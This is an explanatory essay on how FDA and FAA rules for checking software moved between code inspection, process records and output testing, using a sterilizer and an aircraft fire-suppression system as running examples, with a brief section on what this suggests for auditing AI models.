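# From inspecting code to testing outputs: software assurance in drug making, aviation and medical devices, and what it suggests for AI audits

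## Three ways to check software, and what changed

Software assurance means gathering evidence that a program is safe and fit for its job. In most trades the buyer decides how much evidence is enough. In drug making, aviation and medical devices, a government regulator also has a say, because a faulty program can spoil a batch of medicine, upset an aircraft in flight or injure a patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Since the 1970s and 1980s, both agencies have had to decide what evidence to accept.

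A programmer writes a program as source code, which is text that a person can read and that other software translates into instructions for the machine. A specification is a document that states what the program must do, precisely enough for a second person to check it. FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology (8/95)* (1995), using a definition from the engineering profession, defines a test as running the system under specified conditions, observing the results and evaluating them. The tester needs the specification because without a written expected result, nobody can tell whether the program passed.

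A regulator's approval is a decision that a company may sell or operate a product. It does not mean that government engineers have read the whole program. The company produces most of the evidence, and the regulator reviews it. Many programs never get an approval of their own. For example, a drug manufacturer decides whether the software that runs its factory is fit for use, and FDA investigators can later visit and ask how the manufacturer decided.

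### A sterilizer, checked three ways

FDA's *Computerized Systems in Drug Establishments (2/83)* (1983), a guide for the agency's own investigators, used a steam sterilizer in a drug factory as an example. Sensors send temperature and pressure readings to a microprocessor, which opens and closes the steam and vacuum valves. A program might have to hold the chamber at 121 °C for 15 minutes. It would read the temperature once a second, opening the steam valve if the chamber was too cool and closing it if it was too hot. A timer would count the seconds spent at or above 121 °C. At 900 seconds, the program would vent the chamber and print a record that the load passed.

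**Design inspection** means judging software by reading its requirements, design and source code. A careful reader of the sterilizer program would notice that someone had typed 112 for 121, or that the timer starts when the steam valve opens instead of when the chamber is hot. FDA had such mistakes in mind when it told drug makers, in *Computerized Drug Processing; Source Code for Process Control Application Programs* (1987), to review the code that controls their processes. Reading the code also shows how the program would handle events that have not happened yet. For example, if the power fails at minute 14 and returns an hour later, a reader can tell whether the timer starts again from zero or counts one more minute and passes a load that has gone cold.

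The FDA guide also warned investigators about deliberate cheating. A program could add a spurious "correction" to the sterilizer's F values, which measure how much killing heat a load has received, whenever they fell outside the limits. An unacceptable cycle would then print as an acceptable one.

Reading code does not reveal faults in the equipment. In another of the guide's examples, a temperature sensor indicates 80 °C, but a faulty signal converter makes the screen show 100 °C. Every line of the program could be right and the load would still be 20 degrees cooler than recorded. Readers also overlook things, since even short programs can be hard to understand fully. Sometimes they cannot get the code at all. In 1983 some vendors already kept parts of their programs secret, so buyers had to trust those parts without inspecting them.

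**Process evidence** consists of records showing how software was built, by whom and under what controls. For the sterilizer, these might be the minutes of a design review, a dated log of every change, and proof that the machine runs the version the factory approved. An inspector could learn from them that an engineer altered the restart routine in March and that nobody repeated the tests afterwards. Skipping those tests matters because a seemingly insignificant change can cause serious trouble elsewhere in a program, as FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) warned.

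Process records are only indirect evidence that software works. A disciplined team can copy a wrong temperature from the specification into the code and then into the test plan, sign off on each step, and still have complete records. Good records make mistakes less likely and easier to trace, but they don't measure the temperature in the chamber.

**Output-based assurance** means judging software by its behaviour in tests or in use, without relying on knowledge of how it works inside. Here an engineer places independent, calibrated thermometers among the load, runs full cycles and compares the readings with the printed record. This catches the mistyped set point, as well as the bad converter and a sticking valve, which reading the code would not reveal. The engineer can see that the load is too cold without knowing why. In 1983 FDA asked for at least three runs in general, under "worst case"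 conditions, and pointed out that a one-hour trial is not enough for equipment that must run for 14 days straight.

But a test shows only what happened under the conditions that someone chose. If each second's sensor reading can be any of 100 temperatures, 900 seconds allow 100^900 possible sequences, a 1 followed by 1,800 zeros, and a factory will test only a tiny fraction of them. This hardly matters for a simple heating loop, because similar temperatures lead to nearly the same behaviour, but it matters a good deal where the program branches, doing one thing or another depending on its inputs. FDA observed in 2002 that branching can hide a defect until long after a product has reached the market, and that software, unlike some hardware, fails without warning. The restart fault appears in testing only if someone cuts the power at minute 14. The false correction is even harder to catch,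 because it acts only on bad cycles, so a series of good test cycles would never trigger it.

These approaches overlap somewhat. Engineers call a test "black-box" when they derive it from the specification alone and "white-box" when they use the source code to choose what to try. White-box testers run the program, but they also need its code, which lets them measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. A low figure would lead them to the sterilizer's untested restart routine. But if the programmer forgot to write a restart routine, even full coverage would not reveal the omission, because there is no unexercised code to find. FDA noted that testing every function does not test all of the code, and that testing all of the code does not show that every necessary function is there.

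Since each kind of evidence misses some problems, specialists usually want a combination. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers write a "dependability case", an argument that typically combines test results with analysis of the system and inevitably also relies on how they built it. Other fields call this a safety case or an assurance case. The Council judged that testing alone is rarely enough to establish high levels of dependability.

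### Verification, validation and intended use

All the rules use the terms verification and validation. Verification means checking that software meets its written specification. Validation means showing that it is fit for its intended use, which is the stated task and conditions for which a system is approved. The difference has practical consequences, though many textbooks treat the words as interchangeable, as FDA has complained.

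Suppose the sterilizer's specification calls for 121 °C for 15 minutes and the program delivers exactly that, so it passes verification. The factory then loads the chamber with tightly wrapped bundles of hose. Steam penetrates these slowly, so the middle of each bundle gets hot only near the end of the cycle, and the hoses come out unsterile because the specification was wrong for this load. If the intended use was loosely packed steel parts, the earlier validation may have been sound, but it does not extend to hoses.

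Verification and validation can each use several kinds of evidence. An engineer can verify the program by reading it or testing it against the specification. Validation can draw on inspections, records and trials with real loads.

In aviation, John Rushby (2011) reported in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. He relied on published incident reports and anecdote because companies do not release their internal data, so "none" may be too strong. Still, if he is roughly right, a perfect check of aircraft code against its specification would have prevented few of those failures.

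Intended use also affects how much evidence a regulator expects. A program that controls a temperature essential to safety needs more evidence than one that only records the temperature for a person to review, even if both run on the same computer.

### Why reading the code of an AI model is not enough

A reader could learn how the sterilizer program behaves by reading it because a person had written that behaviour into the text, including the figure 121 and the rule for opening the valve. To build an AI model by machine learning, developers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers, usually called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The model's behaviour comes from those learned numbers.

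The program itself can be very short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), contains everything needed to train and run a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he wrote. The model has 4,192 learned numbers, according to a MarketNews summary, while ChatGPT has billions. After about a minute of training on a laptop, it invents plausible new personal names. A competent programmer can follow all 200 lines and understand how the numbers are set and used, but still can't predict which names will come out. If the same program is trained on a list of towns, it will invent town names instead.

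A learned model could control the sterilizer instead. The code would multiply the sensor readings by several thousand numbers, add up the results and open the steam valve if the total is above zero. The number 121 would not appear anywhere. Even if the code has no mistakes, reading it doesn't reveal at what temperature the valve will close. An auditor with access to the numbers can print them all, but nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a line of ordinary code. In its 2002 guidance, FDA expects a maker to trace each function in the code back to an element of the design specification, but there is no comparable way to trace one of the model's numbers back to a requirement.

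The first problem in checking a general-purpose model is specifying what it should do. The FDA held in 2002 that nobody can validate software without requirements documented in advance. A sterilizer has a short list of requirements, but a chatbot that answers legal questions and writes code has no complete list, and its intended use is close to "whatever the user asks". This weakens testing as well as code inspection, because the tester has less to compare the output with. Process evidence is less affected, because developers can still record what data they used, what they changed and who approved the release.

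### No single switch from code to outputs

Some software rules in older industries shifted from reading code toward testing what the software does, supposedly because reading code became too laborious as programs grew. People who want to audit AI models by their outputs sometimes look to these industries for a precedent. But aviation largely did not make this shift, and drug regulators had earlier moved the opposite way, from relying on tests of the finished product toward controlling how the factory makes it. In 2002, FDA told device makers not to try to "test quality into" software after writing it. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives manufacturers more freedom in how they test, but repeats that testing alone is often insufficient.

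The three industries also put their software to different uses:

- **Factory software** helps to make the product but does not go out with it, so the manufacturer judges whether it is fit for its intended use and FDA can inspect how it did so.
- **Aircraft software** wins approval only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, usually by way of DO-178, industry guidance that, as Rushby describes it, demands more evidence of correctness the worse a failure would be.
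- **Device software** is part of the product that treats or diagnoses the patient, or is the whole product, so its maker must validate it as part of the device's design.

The rules show what regulators asked for, but not whether it worked. Evidence on that comes from several sources, none of them satisfactory alone. Statisticians can calculate how long software must run without failure to support a claimed failure rate, provided that the tests resemble real use. In experiments, researchers give people programs with known faults and compare the faults found by reading the code with those found by testing. This is the fairest comparison available, though the programs are often small. Recall and incident records describe products in real use, but they include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and they seldom show how many similar products ran without trouble.

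Accident and fraud investigators can learn much more about a single case. They may obtain the code, test results and internal messages, and so explain why a check failed, but they cannot tell from one disaster how often such failures happen. Researchers who interview certifiers or watch them work learn things that appear in no rule, such as when a reviewer trusts a company's engineers instead of checking their work. Their samples are small and depend on who agrees to talk. Audits of AI models are the newest source of evidence, and the auditor often has little to examine except the outputs.

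## How the rules for factory software changed

The rules for factory software grew out of the rules for making medicines. By the time computers spread through drug factories, FDA had already changed its view of how a company should prove that a medicine is good, and it applied the new view to software.

### From testing the product to validating the process

Before 1963, FDA could show that a drug maker's process had failed only by analysing samples of the finished product and finding departures from the specification. This account comes from Bernard "Bud" Loftus, a former FDA official, whose history of the subject is a main source for Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *A Literature Review of Pharmaceutical Process Validation* (2003). From 1963 the law required manufacturers to follow "current good manufacturing practice", a set of rules about how a factory operates, and allowed FDA to inspect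 factories. Regulators still struggled to demand better processes until the late 1960s and early 1970s, when several serious failures gave them clear faults to point to. These included poorly mixed tablets of very potent drugs and large bottles of injectable fluid that were not sterile.

One of the worst began in 1970. Over five months, eight US hospitals recorded 150 bloodstream infections and nine deaths among patients on intravenous drips, according to *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971), a CDC bulletin. All eight hospitals used fluids from Abbott Laboratories, which had been phasing in a new bottle cap. The new cap lacked the natural rubber in the old one, which had happened to inhibit the two species of bacteria involved. As the bottles cooled after sterilization, bacteria from the factory got into the caps and survived. Later estimates put the total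 at 2,000 to 8,000 infections.

Tests on finished bottles had not caught the problem. In a note added in 1997, CDC reported that the required sampling scheme missed 98% of lots in which 1% of the bottles were contaminated. Small samples combined with a retest rule can produce a miss rate that high. If a tester opens 20 bottles at random from such a lot, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If the rules allow a second sample of 20 and reject the lot only when both samples contain a bad bottle, the chance of rejection is about 18% of 18%, or 3%. For a 95% chance of finding even one bad bottle, the tester would have to open about 300 bottles, which could then not be sold.

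Loftus and a colleague at FDA, Ted Byers, argued that manufacturers should prove the process instead. FDA questioned whether makers of these fluids could ensure sterility and in 1976 proposed special rules for them. It never finalized those rules (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2018). But in 1978 the agency revised its general manufacturing rules to require validation, and told its inspectors that a validated process is one "proved to do what it purports or is represented to do". *A Brief History Of Parenteral Process Validation* (Gorsky, 2020) quotes that definition and notes that the proof was to come from data gathered from development into routine production.

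For a sterilizer, process validation means running trials with thermometers in the load, under the hardest conditions allowed in production, and then keeping the settings that worked. After that, the manufacturer relies heavily on each cycle's record of time and temperature. It now tests the process that makes the bottles and relies less on testing samples of the bottles.

FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) says that quality "cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product", a phrase people in the industry still repeat. In one of its examples, an infant warmer failed because of a bad weld. Visual inspection had missed the defect, which only expensive equipment or a destructive test would have found. The guideline also says that end-product testing "plays a major role" in nearly all cases. In another example, a manufacturer's heart valves met every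 specification for materials and dimensions, but machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire frames, which later cracked inside patients. FDA thought that fatigue tests on production units, under conditions like those in the body, could have revealed the fault.

Gorsky, a consultant who spent decades in the industry, writes that in practice many companies reduced validation to making three consecutive batches and documenting them. Management saw this as a "necessary evil", and even regulators did not take problems in the three "golden" batches as a sign that the approach was failing. So treating validation as paperwork was a well-established habit before most drug makers began validating computers.

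### Source code as a production record

As early as 1976, FDA advised its inspectors about computers, telling them that they did not need detailed knowledge of electronics. Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Perspective on Computer Validation* (2007), a history by people who did this work, quotes that advice and a firmer statement from 1977 that the accuracy and validation of the program were among the most important aspects of computer control.

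The first substantial instructions came in FDA's *Computerized Systems in Drug Establishments* (1983), the inspection guide with the sterilizer example. FDA asked investigators to work out how a program turned its inputs into actions, for instance by drawing a simple flow chart, but they did not have to review a copy of the program. Usually someone had written out the steps in plain English before automating them, and that document would be useful to read. Investigators were also to check the computer's results themselves by repeating a calculation by hand, comparing a sensor's reading with the one on the screen, or walking to the warehouse to see whether a batch of ingredients was in the location the computer listed.

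One of the guide's examples is a program that can record only two lots of an ingredient. When an operator uses three, the program adds the third lot's quantity to the second, so the batch record is wrong even though nobody typed anything incorrectly. Reading the code would expose this limit, and so would a test with three lots, if someone thought to run one.

FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability to Hardware and Software* (1984) then settled how the existing rules applied. Hardware counted as equipment, which a factory must maintain and calibrate. Application software, programs written to a user's requirements for a particular task, counted as records. Treating software as records had a large consequence because a drug factory must keep a master production record, the approved recipe for a product, and responsible people must review it before anyone uses it.

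In April 1987, FDA treated the source code of process-control programs, with its supporting documents, as part of the master production record, because some of the quantities, temperatures and order of steps that a factory run by hand keeps on paper exist only in the program when the factory is automated. The manufacturer had to review and approve the code before using it, and then keep it. Reviewers were to check that the specifications, sequences, decision rules and formulas had been entered correctly, and to remove "dead code", instructions that no longer run and are usually left over from an earlier version. Flow diagrams and explanations could help reviewers, but were "not an acceptable substitute for source code itself".

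For factory software, FDA began with descriptions, records and spot checks in 1983 and moved to code in 1987, contrary to the popular story that regulators started with code and later turned to outputs. The two documents address different readers, since the 1983 remark concerned what a visiting investigator needs to see and the 1987 policy concerned what the manufacturer must do. Even so, the 1987 policy made design inspection an explicit duty, and FDA still lists the policy as final.

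However, it covers only programs "written to specified user requirements" and used to control drug processes. That description fits a control program that a drug maker commissions for its own sterilizer much better than it fits a standard package that thousands of companies buy, and drug makers came to rely more and more on standard packages.

### Installation, operation, performance

Companies now needed a routine for validating computers. In the late 1980s they borrowed the one they already used for equipment, partly because FDA knew and accepted it, as Pharmaceutical Technology explains. It has three stages, and engineers usually refer to them by their initials:

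- **Installation qualification (IQ)** checks that the right hardware and the right version of the program are in place and correctly connected.
- **Operational qualification (OQ)** exercises the functions one at a time, including limits and alarms. An engineer might feed the sterilizer a reading of 120 °C and see whether the timer stops.
- **Performance qualification (PQ)** runs the whole system on its real job, with real loads and the factory's own operators.

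The equipment routine was an odd fit for software. It treats a program more like a boiler, to be installed, switched on and checked for performance. Software engineers already had their own methods, such as testing each small unit of code and then testing the units together. Many companies combined the two approaches.

In the mid-1990s they also replaced an earlier step-by-step plan of work with one called the V model. A team works down the left side of the V, writing what the users need, then what the system must do, then how its parts will do it. The team then works up the right side, testing each of these in reverse order, so that every written requirement has a matching test. This makes omissions easier to see, but it depends heavily on the requirements. The 2007 history, written by practitioners, reports an informal poll of others in their field, who answered that user requirements were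 still the main difficulty.

### GAMP and the problem of bought-in software

After several important FDA inspections in the late 1980s and early 1990s, a small group of experts in Britain, including staff of Glaxo, Wellcome and ICI, decided that the industry needed its own guidance. In 1991 they began work on what became GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice). Members received the first GAMP document, a guide for suppliers, in March 1994 (Wyn, 2021, *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!*). The drug companies evidently saw early on that much of the evidence they needed would have to come from the firms that wrote their software.

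A second version followed in 1996 and a third in 1998. GAMP 4, in 2001, extended the guidance from manufacturing to laboratories, clinical trials and other regulated work, and added risk management. GAMP 5 made risk central in 2008, and its second edition came out in 2022. Drug companies treat GAMP as the standard, although it is not law, and FDA's current guidance refers manufacturers to the second edition of GAMP 5 for testing and validation methods.

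GAMP's best-known tool is a set of software categories, which a company uses to decide roughly how much work to do and of what kind. GAMP 5 has four categories, numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5. It dropped category 2, which GAMP 4 used for firmware, the software built into instruments.

| GAMP 5 category | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure software | An operating system or database | A record of the version and correct installation; tests of the applications that run on it |
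| 3. Non-configured product | Software that comes with a laboratory instrument and runs as supplied | An assessment of the supplier where the risk calls for it; tests against the buyer's requirements |
| 4. Configured product | A warehouse system set up for one company's materials and approvals | An assessment of the supplier; tests of the functions as configured |
| 5. Custom application | A control program written for one factory's sterilizer | Full specifications, review of design and code, and tests at every level |

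GAMP treats these categories as a continuum, since a configured product with a few custom formulas falls between 4 and 5. The drug company or its contractor is normally expected to read source code only for category 5 software. For everything else, the company assesses the supplier and tests what the product does.

This made sense because the buyer of a standard product often cannot get the code. Even with the code, its staff would have to read a large program that strangers wrote and that will change with the next update. The supplier is better placed to find coding mistakes, and thousands of other customers use the same program every day. But the supplier cannot know how a particular factory will configure the product or what will depend on it, and the buyer can test both.

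The drawback is that the buyer now depends on the supplier's honesty and competence. In 1983, FDA conceded that a buyer had to accept the hidden parts of a program "on faith", but it still held the drug maker responsible and ruled that a vendor's certificate of suitability was not enough. Companies therefore sent auditors to examine suppliers' development records, a form of indirect process evidence. To avoid duplicate audits of the same supplier, an industry association set up a shared store of audit reports. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the store had "varying success".

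Code reading declined in drug factories mostly because companies started buying different kinds of software, not because FDA repealed any rules. The industry sorted its software into categories, and most new purchases fell outside the only category where someone was expected to read the code.

### The electronic-records rule

In 1991, drug companies that wanted to save paper asked FDA whether an electronic signature could replace the handwritten one required on a master production record. FDA answered in 1997 with a much wider regulation, which ended up adding a great deal of paperwork. Known as Part 11 after its place in the federal code, it set conditions for trusting electronic records and signatures wherever FDA's other rules require a record. Among other things, companies had to validate the systems that hold such records and keep an audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed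 or deleted what.

An audit trail is especially useful process evidence because the computer records it as the work happens. But companies could not tell how widely the rule applied. Some of the advice about validation in general was also extreme in this period. Pharmaceutical Technology describes a time when some people thought a company had to validate its computers' operating system and audit the firm that sold it, and a consultant who wanted a formal change-control record for replacing a printer's toner cartridge.

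In February 2003, FDA withdrew its earlier guidance on the rule, and in August it issued a single, narrower interpretation. The rule itself stayed in force, but the agency said it would use "enforcement discretion" for some requirements, including the validation of record-keeping systems, meaning that it would not normally enforce them. Manufacturers still had to validate the software that runs production. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) explains that this duty comes from a separate rule, which the 2003 policy does not affect.

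### Computer software assurance, step by step

By this time the industry called the whole documented routine computerized system validation, or CSV. FDA's newer approach is computer software assurance, or CSA. The agency published a draft in September 2022 and a final version in September 2025, then reissued the final version in February 2026 to match a new quality regulation for medical devices.

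CSA applies to the factories and quality systems of companies that make medical devices. FDA's drug centre was consulted on the text but did not issue it, so CSA does not replace the 1987 source-code policy, which is for drug makers. CSA replaces one section of the agency's 2002 guidance on software validation, and the rest of that guidance still covers the software inside devices. But many companies make both drugs and devices, and GAMP's users work in both industries, so CSA is likely to influence drug makers too.

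A manufacturer starts with the software's **intended use**. It asks whether each function is part of production or the quality system, supports them from outside, or is unrelated to them. Email and accounting software are unrelated and need no validation. One product can have several uses. In FDA's example, staff use a spreadsheet to record the times and temperatures of a curing process. If they do nothing else with it, the software maker's own checks and a correct installation may be enough. If they add a formula that calculates whether the process is performing well, the manufacturer may have to validate the formula.

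The manufacturer next assesses **process risk**, which is high if a failure could cause a quality problem that would foreseeably make the device unsafe. Controlling a sterilizer's temperature is therefore high-risk, but recording it for review usually isn't. The manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable" failures even if they are unlikely, and FDA's example is a power cut. A company that followed this advice would have a reason to test the restart at minute 14, which an ordinary set of sterilizer tests would miss.

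The manufacturer then chooses its **assurance activities**. In scripted testing, someone writes down the steps and expected results beforehand, and the tester follows them. In unscripted testing, the tester decides what to try, perhaps by guessing from experience where the program is likely to break, or by exploring it and using each result to choose what to try next. FDA suggests more rigour, such as scripted tests or a mixture, where the risk is high, and unscripted tests where it is not. It leaves room for the reverse, since an inventive tester can sometimes find faults in a critical function that scripted tests would miss, and a simple script can be easy to automate.

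In the last step, the company records the software's intended use, the result of the risk analysis, what was tested, what went wrong, whether the software is acceptable, and who did the work and when. FDA's sample record for a low-risk spreadsheet that graphs defects fits on about a page. In that example, the tester typed words into a field meant for numbers, and the row immediately showed an error. The company added a rule to reject such entries, and the retest passed. FDA asks for no more evidence than the risk requires, and prefers logs that the software already keeps to paper copies and screenshots.

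The manufacturer considers each function separately, so parts of the same software can be tested very differently. The 2025 version describes a purchased system for handling products that fail their specifications. Exploratory testing is enough for the part that opens a new case, because staff have other ways to set the affected products aside. Another part prompts the user to decide whether products already sold need correcting or removing. If that prompt fails to appear, unsafe devices could stay in use, so the manufacturer writes a detailed test script, tests the ways the function could fail and repeats the tests in various scenarios.

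### The restocking example

FDA's clearest example is software that orders materials and sends them to the production line. In the first version of the example, the software sends the wrong plastic, but a qualified person checks all materials before use and should reject it. The mix-up is a quality problem but should not make a device unsafe, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate, which FDA treats as "not high". The manufacturer has already evaluated the vendor and configured the system, and it does whatever further checks that level of risk calls for.

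In the second version, the software also checks the materials, without a person looking at them first. Here FDA has the manufacturer rate the risk as high, because a failure could put the wrong plastic into a device. The assurance must match the harm that such a device could do to a patient. The manufacturer can count earlier work on the barcode scanners and the database that identifies materials, but it must do the rest to the higher standard.

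As a hypothetical example, if the software sends the wrong material once in 1,000 deliveries and the person catches 95 of every 100 mistakes, wrong material reaches production once in 20,000 deliveries. Without the person, the automated check has to catch 95 in 100 to do as well, and the manufacturer needs evidence that it does. The ordering function may be identical in both factories, so reading its code would not show why one factory needs more proof than the other.

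The human check is the weak point, because the example assumes that the qualified person will notice errors, and people who check a reliable machine all day may stop looking closely. FDA itself had described a failed human check in 1983. An operator revising the directions on a drug label accidentally deleted "100 ml" from another part of the text and typed "150 ml" in its place. The proofreaders missed the error because their procedure was to read only the parts that were supposed to change. A manufacturer that reduces its software testing because it relies on a human check should also have some evidence that the check works.

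### How far the rules really moved

CSA gives more weight to what software does in use. Manufacturers have more freedom to choose tests and can count continuous monitoring after installation as part of the evidence. In the example of the purchased quality system, the company evaluates the vendor, installs the product and tests its functions, but never reads its code.

But FDA's guidance repeats the agency's older view that testing by itself is often insufficient, and much of what it offers in place of more testing is process evidence. A manufacturer can look at how the vendor develops software, what certificates it holds and how it handles security, and then use the vendor's own validation as a starting point. For some lower-risk functions, FDA says, this "may be all the assurance that is needed". The agency also accepts that a device maker may have no practical way to audit a large software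 vendor in person, and allows the maker to combine other sources of information instead.

In 1983, a vendor's certificate alone was not enough. For a low-risk function in a standard product, it is now possible that nobody at the factory has read the code or run a test beyond checking the installation. The manufacturer still has to evaluate the vendor and remains responsible for the result, but in such a case it relies on documents about the vendor's work.

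No single rule was changed from reading code to testing outputs. People usually compare a 1987 rule about reading code with a 2026 rule about testing by risk, but the two cover different industries. The 1987 rule is for drugs and is still listed as final. The 2026 rule is for device factories, and it replaced a section of a 2002 guidance that already favoured a risk-based approach.

### The case for CSA, and the complaint that it is old

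The strongest argument for CSA is that the old routine wasted effort. If a company writes as much documentation for a training database as for a sterilizer, its best testers spend their time on documents and screenshots for software that is unlikely to hurt anyone. RQA's *FDA guidance on Computer Software Assurance* (2026), a summary by a professional body for quality specialists, presents the guidance as a way to shift effort from excessive documentation to the functions that could affect patients, products or data. Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026) goes further, saying the guidance "fundamentally changes" how manufacturers validate this kind of software.

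People have complained about the paperwork since validation began. In the early years, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, staff told the people introducing computer validation that their job was "to implement systems, not to write documents". John Sharp, formerly a senior British medicines inspector, thought that process validation in the United States was turning into something like a cult, and blamed the industry as well as FDA. James Akers, an American consultant, observed that it served as an excuse to do nothing new, which held back scientists' and engineers' creativity. According to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, FDA's officials had never wanted to prescribe so much detail, but companies asked for precise instructions and then objected to them.

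The cost may be smaller than the complaints suggest. The same review cites a French manufacturer where validation made up about 1.2% of the plant's total costs and 7.8% of its quality department's costs. These figures come from one company and cover process validation in general, so they don't establish what computer validation costs elsewhere. They also leave out any improvements the company decided not to make.

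There is also little evidence yet that CSA makes factories safer. FDA writes that it "believes" a risk-based approach will focus manufacturers' efforts better, which is a reasonable prediction. Testing it would require comparing the faults that reach production under the old and new routines, but the final guidance is little more than a year old.

Some practitioners make a different objection, that CSA repackages what good companies were already doing, and they have a strong case. FDA says it is applying the risk-based approach of its 2002 guidance to production software. GAMP 4 introduced risk management in 2001. In the 1990s, Sharp argued that the need for validation should rise with the hazard to the patient and fall as the design and other controls improve, which is close to the logic of the restocking example. Medmarc's *FDA’s Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management*,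 a commentary from an insurer of device makers, calls the guidance "not a groundbreaking policy document".

Industry groups also wanted FDA to bring the text closer to international guidance on quality risk, and questioned its title, which they feared would clash with existing definitions. According to *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025), FDA added examples and a section of definitions but largely kept its own terms. A company that works in several countries may therefore have to explain the same practice in two sets of terms.

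Even if the principles are old, FDA's permission to document less is useful. A quality manager who fears an inspection has good reason to keep extra signed screenshots, whatever GAMP advises, because nobody gets into trouble for having too much evidence. With CSA, that manager can cite FDA's own guidance to show that a short record of an unscripted test can be enough. It may also make the manager's job harder, because a company that has tested less must be able to explain why the risk was low.

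## How the rules for aircraft software changed

Developers of aircraft software have less freedom than device makers do under CSA. DO-178 lists the results they must achieve. For the most critical software, the list covers the requirements, the design, the source code, the tests and even the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code.

RTCA, an American standards organization, publishes DO-178 jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Industry and government experts write it by consensus, in meetings that anyone may attend. Nearly everyone who makes software for airliners uses DO-178, although it is not law. Rushby notes that the FAA accepts it as "a means, but not the only means" of winning approval.

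### Four versions in thirty years

The first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982 and revision A in 1985. Revision B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite that kept little of either. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study by two NASA researchers for the FAA, recounts this history. Revision B increased the number of software levels to five and added tables showing which objectives apply at each level. An objective is a result, such as source code that complies with its requirements. DO-178 also suggests activities for reaching each objective, but a company may propose others.

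The committee for revision C met from 2005 to 2011, and regulators recognized its work in 2013. Pothon (2012) writes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee aimed to update the text "without raising the bar", because the industry thought revision B already balanced effort and confidence well. Revision C corrects errors and clarifies disputed passages. Separate supplements cover newer techniques, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software.

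The rules in force today are still largely those of 1992. Rushby thinks the slow pace of change has suited aviation, because passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar and big changes to them come 10 or 20 years apart. He doubts that one set of rules would work as well for medical devices, which vary much more.

### How a possible failure sets the level

The level depends on what could happen if the software failed. Safety engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working, or if it worked wrongly or started when it should not, which is often more dangerous than stopping.

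Suppose a system detects fire in the cargo hold and releases an extinguishing gas. If the software did nothing during a fire, the aircraft could be lost. If it released the gas when there was no fire, the crew would have none left for a real one, which is less serious because it causes harm only if a fire breaks out later in the flight. The worst outcome sets the level, so this software would be Level A. The engineers might be able to justify a lower level by changing the design, for instance by giving the crew a handle that releases the gas without the software.

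| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or increase in the crew's workload | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, or extra work that the crew can easily handle | 28 | 26 |
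| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The figures for Level B are Rushby's, and those for Level C come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes passenger entertainment as a typical Level E system.

Some of the growth in the number of objectives between DO-178B and DO-178C comes from listing duties in the tables that DO-178B had mentioned only in its text. The count is only a rough guide to effort, since one objective can concern a single plan while another requires testing every decision in the program. The biggest increase is from Level D to Level C, where developers first have to show evidence about the detailed design and the source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but people independent of the developers must carry out more of the checks.

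None of these objectives measures how often the software fails, even though regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. More critical software gets more checks for correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum and discusses the idea that extra checking raises the chance that the software has no dangerous faults.

### One requirement, from aircraft to test

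Suppose the aircraft's designers give the fire software one job: to release the gas when there is a fire in the hold. The developers turn this into a high-level requirement. According to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, a high-level requirement states how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. This one might read: "When the system is armed, and either the smoke detector or the heat sensor signals a fire, command the release of the gas." A reviewer checks that the requirement matches what the designers asked for and is accurate and consistent.

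The developers then write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from. For example, the software might have to read each sensor ten times a second and act only after three readings in a row agree. The developers added this rule themselves to avoid false alarms, and it delays the gas by up to 0.3 seconds. DO-178 calls such an addition a derived requirement. The developers have to send it to the safety engineers and explain why they added it, because a sensible choice inside the software can cause trouble elsewhere in the aircraft.

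Next, a programmer writes the source code and a reviewer compares it with the low-level requirements. This comparison is design inspection. It's compulsory from Level C upward, and at Levels A and B the reviewer must be independent.

Testers then run the compiled program through tests based on the requirements, including tests of abnormal events such as a broken sensor wire. If the requirements don't cover a broken wire, someone has to write one that specifies what the software should do.

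All these items must be traceable, with records linking the aircraft-level requirement to the high-level requirement, then to the low-level requirements, the code, the tests and the results. DO-178C requires the links to work in both directions, so people can follow them down to find any requirement that lacks code or a test, and up from the code to check that each part has a reason to be there.

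This work comes with a great deal of evidence about how it was done. Developers write plans and standards in advance, and auditors check that they followed them. Reviewers, many of whom work for the company seeking approval, examine the project at set stages. Even Level D software must meet every objective for configuration management, the control of versions and changes. One reason to keep old tools as well as old code, according to Holloway and Graydon, is that a different version of a compiler can turn the same source code into slightly different instructions.

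### Modified condition/decision coverage

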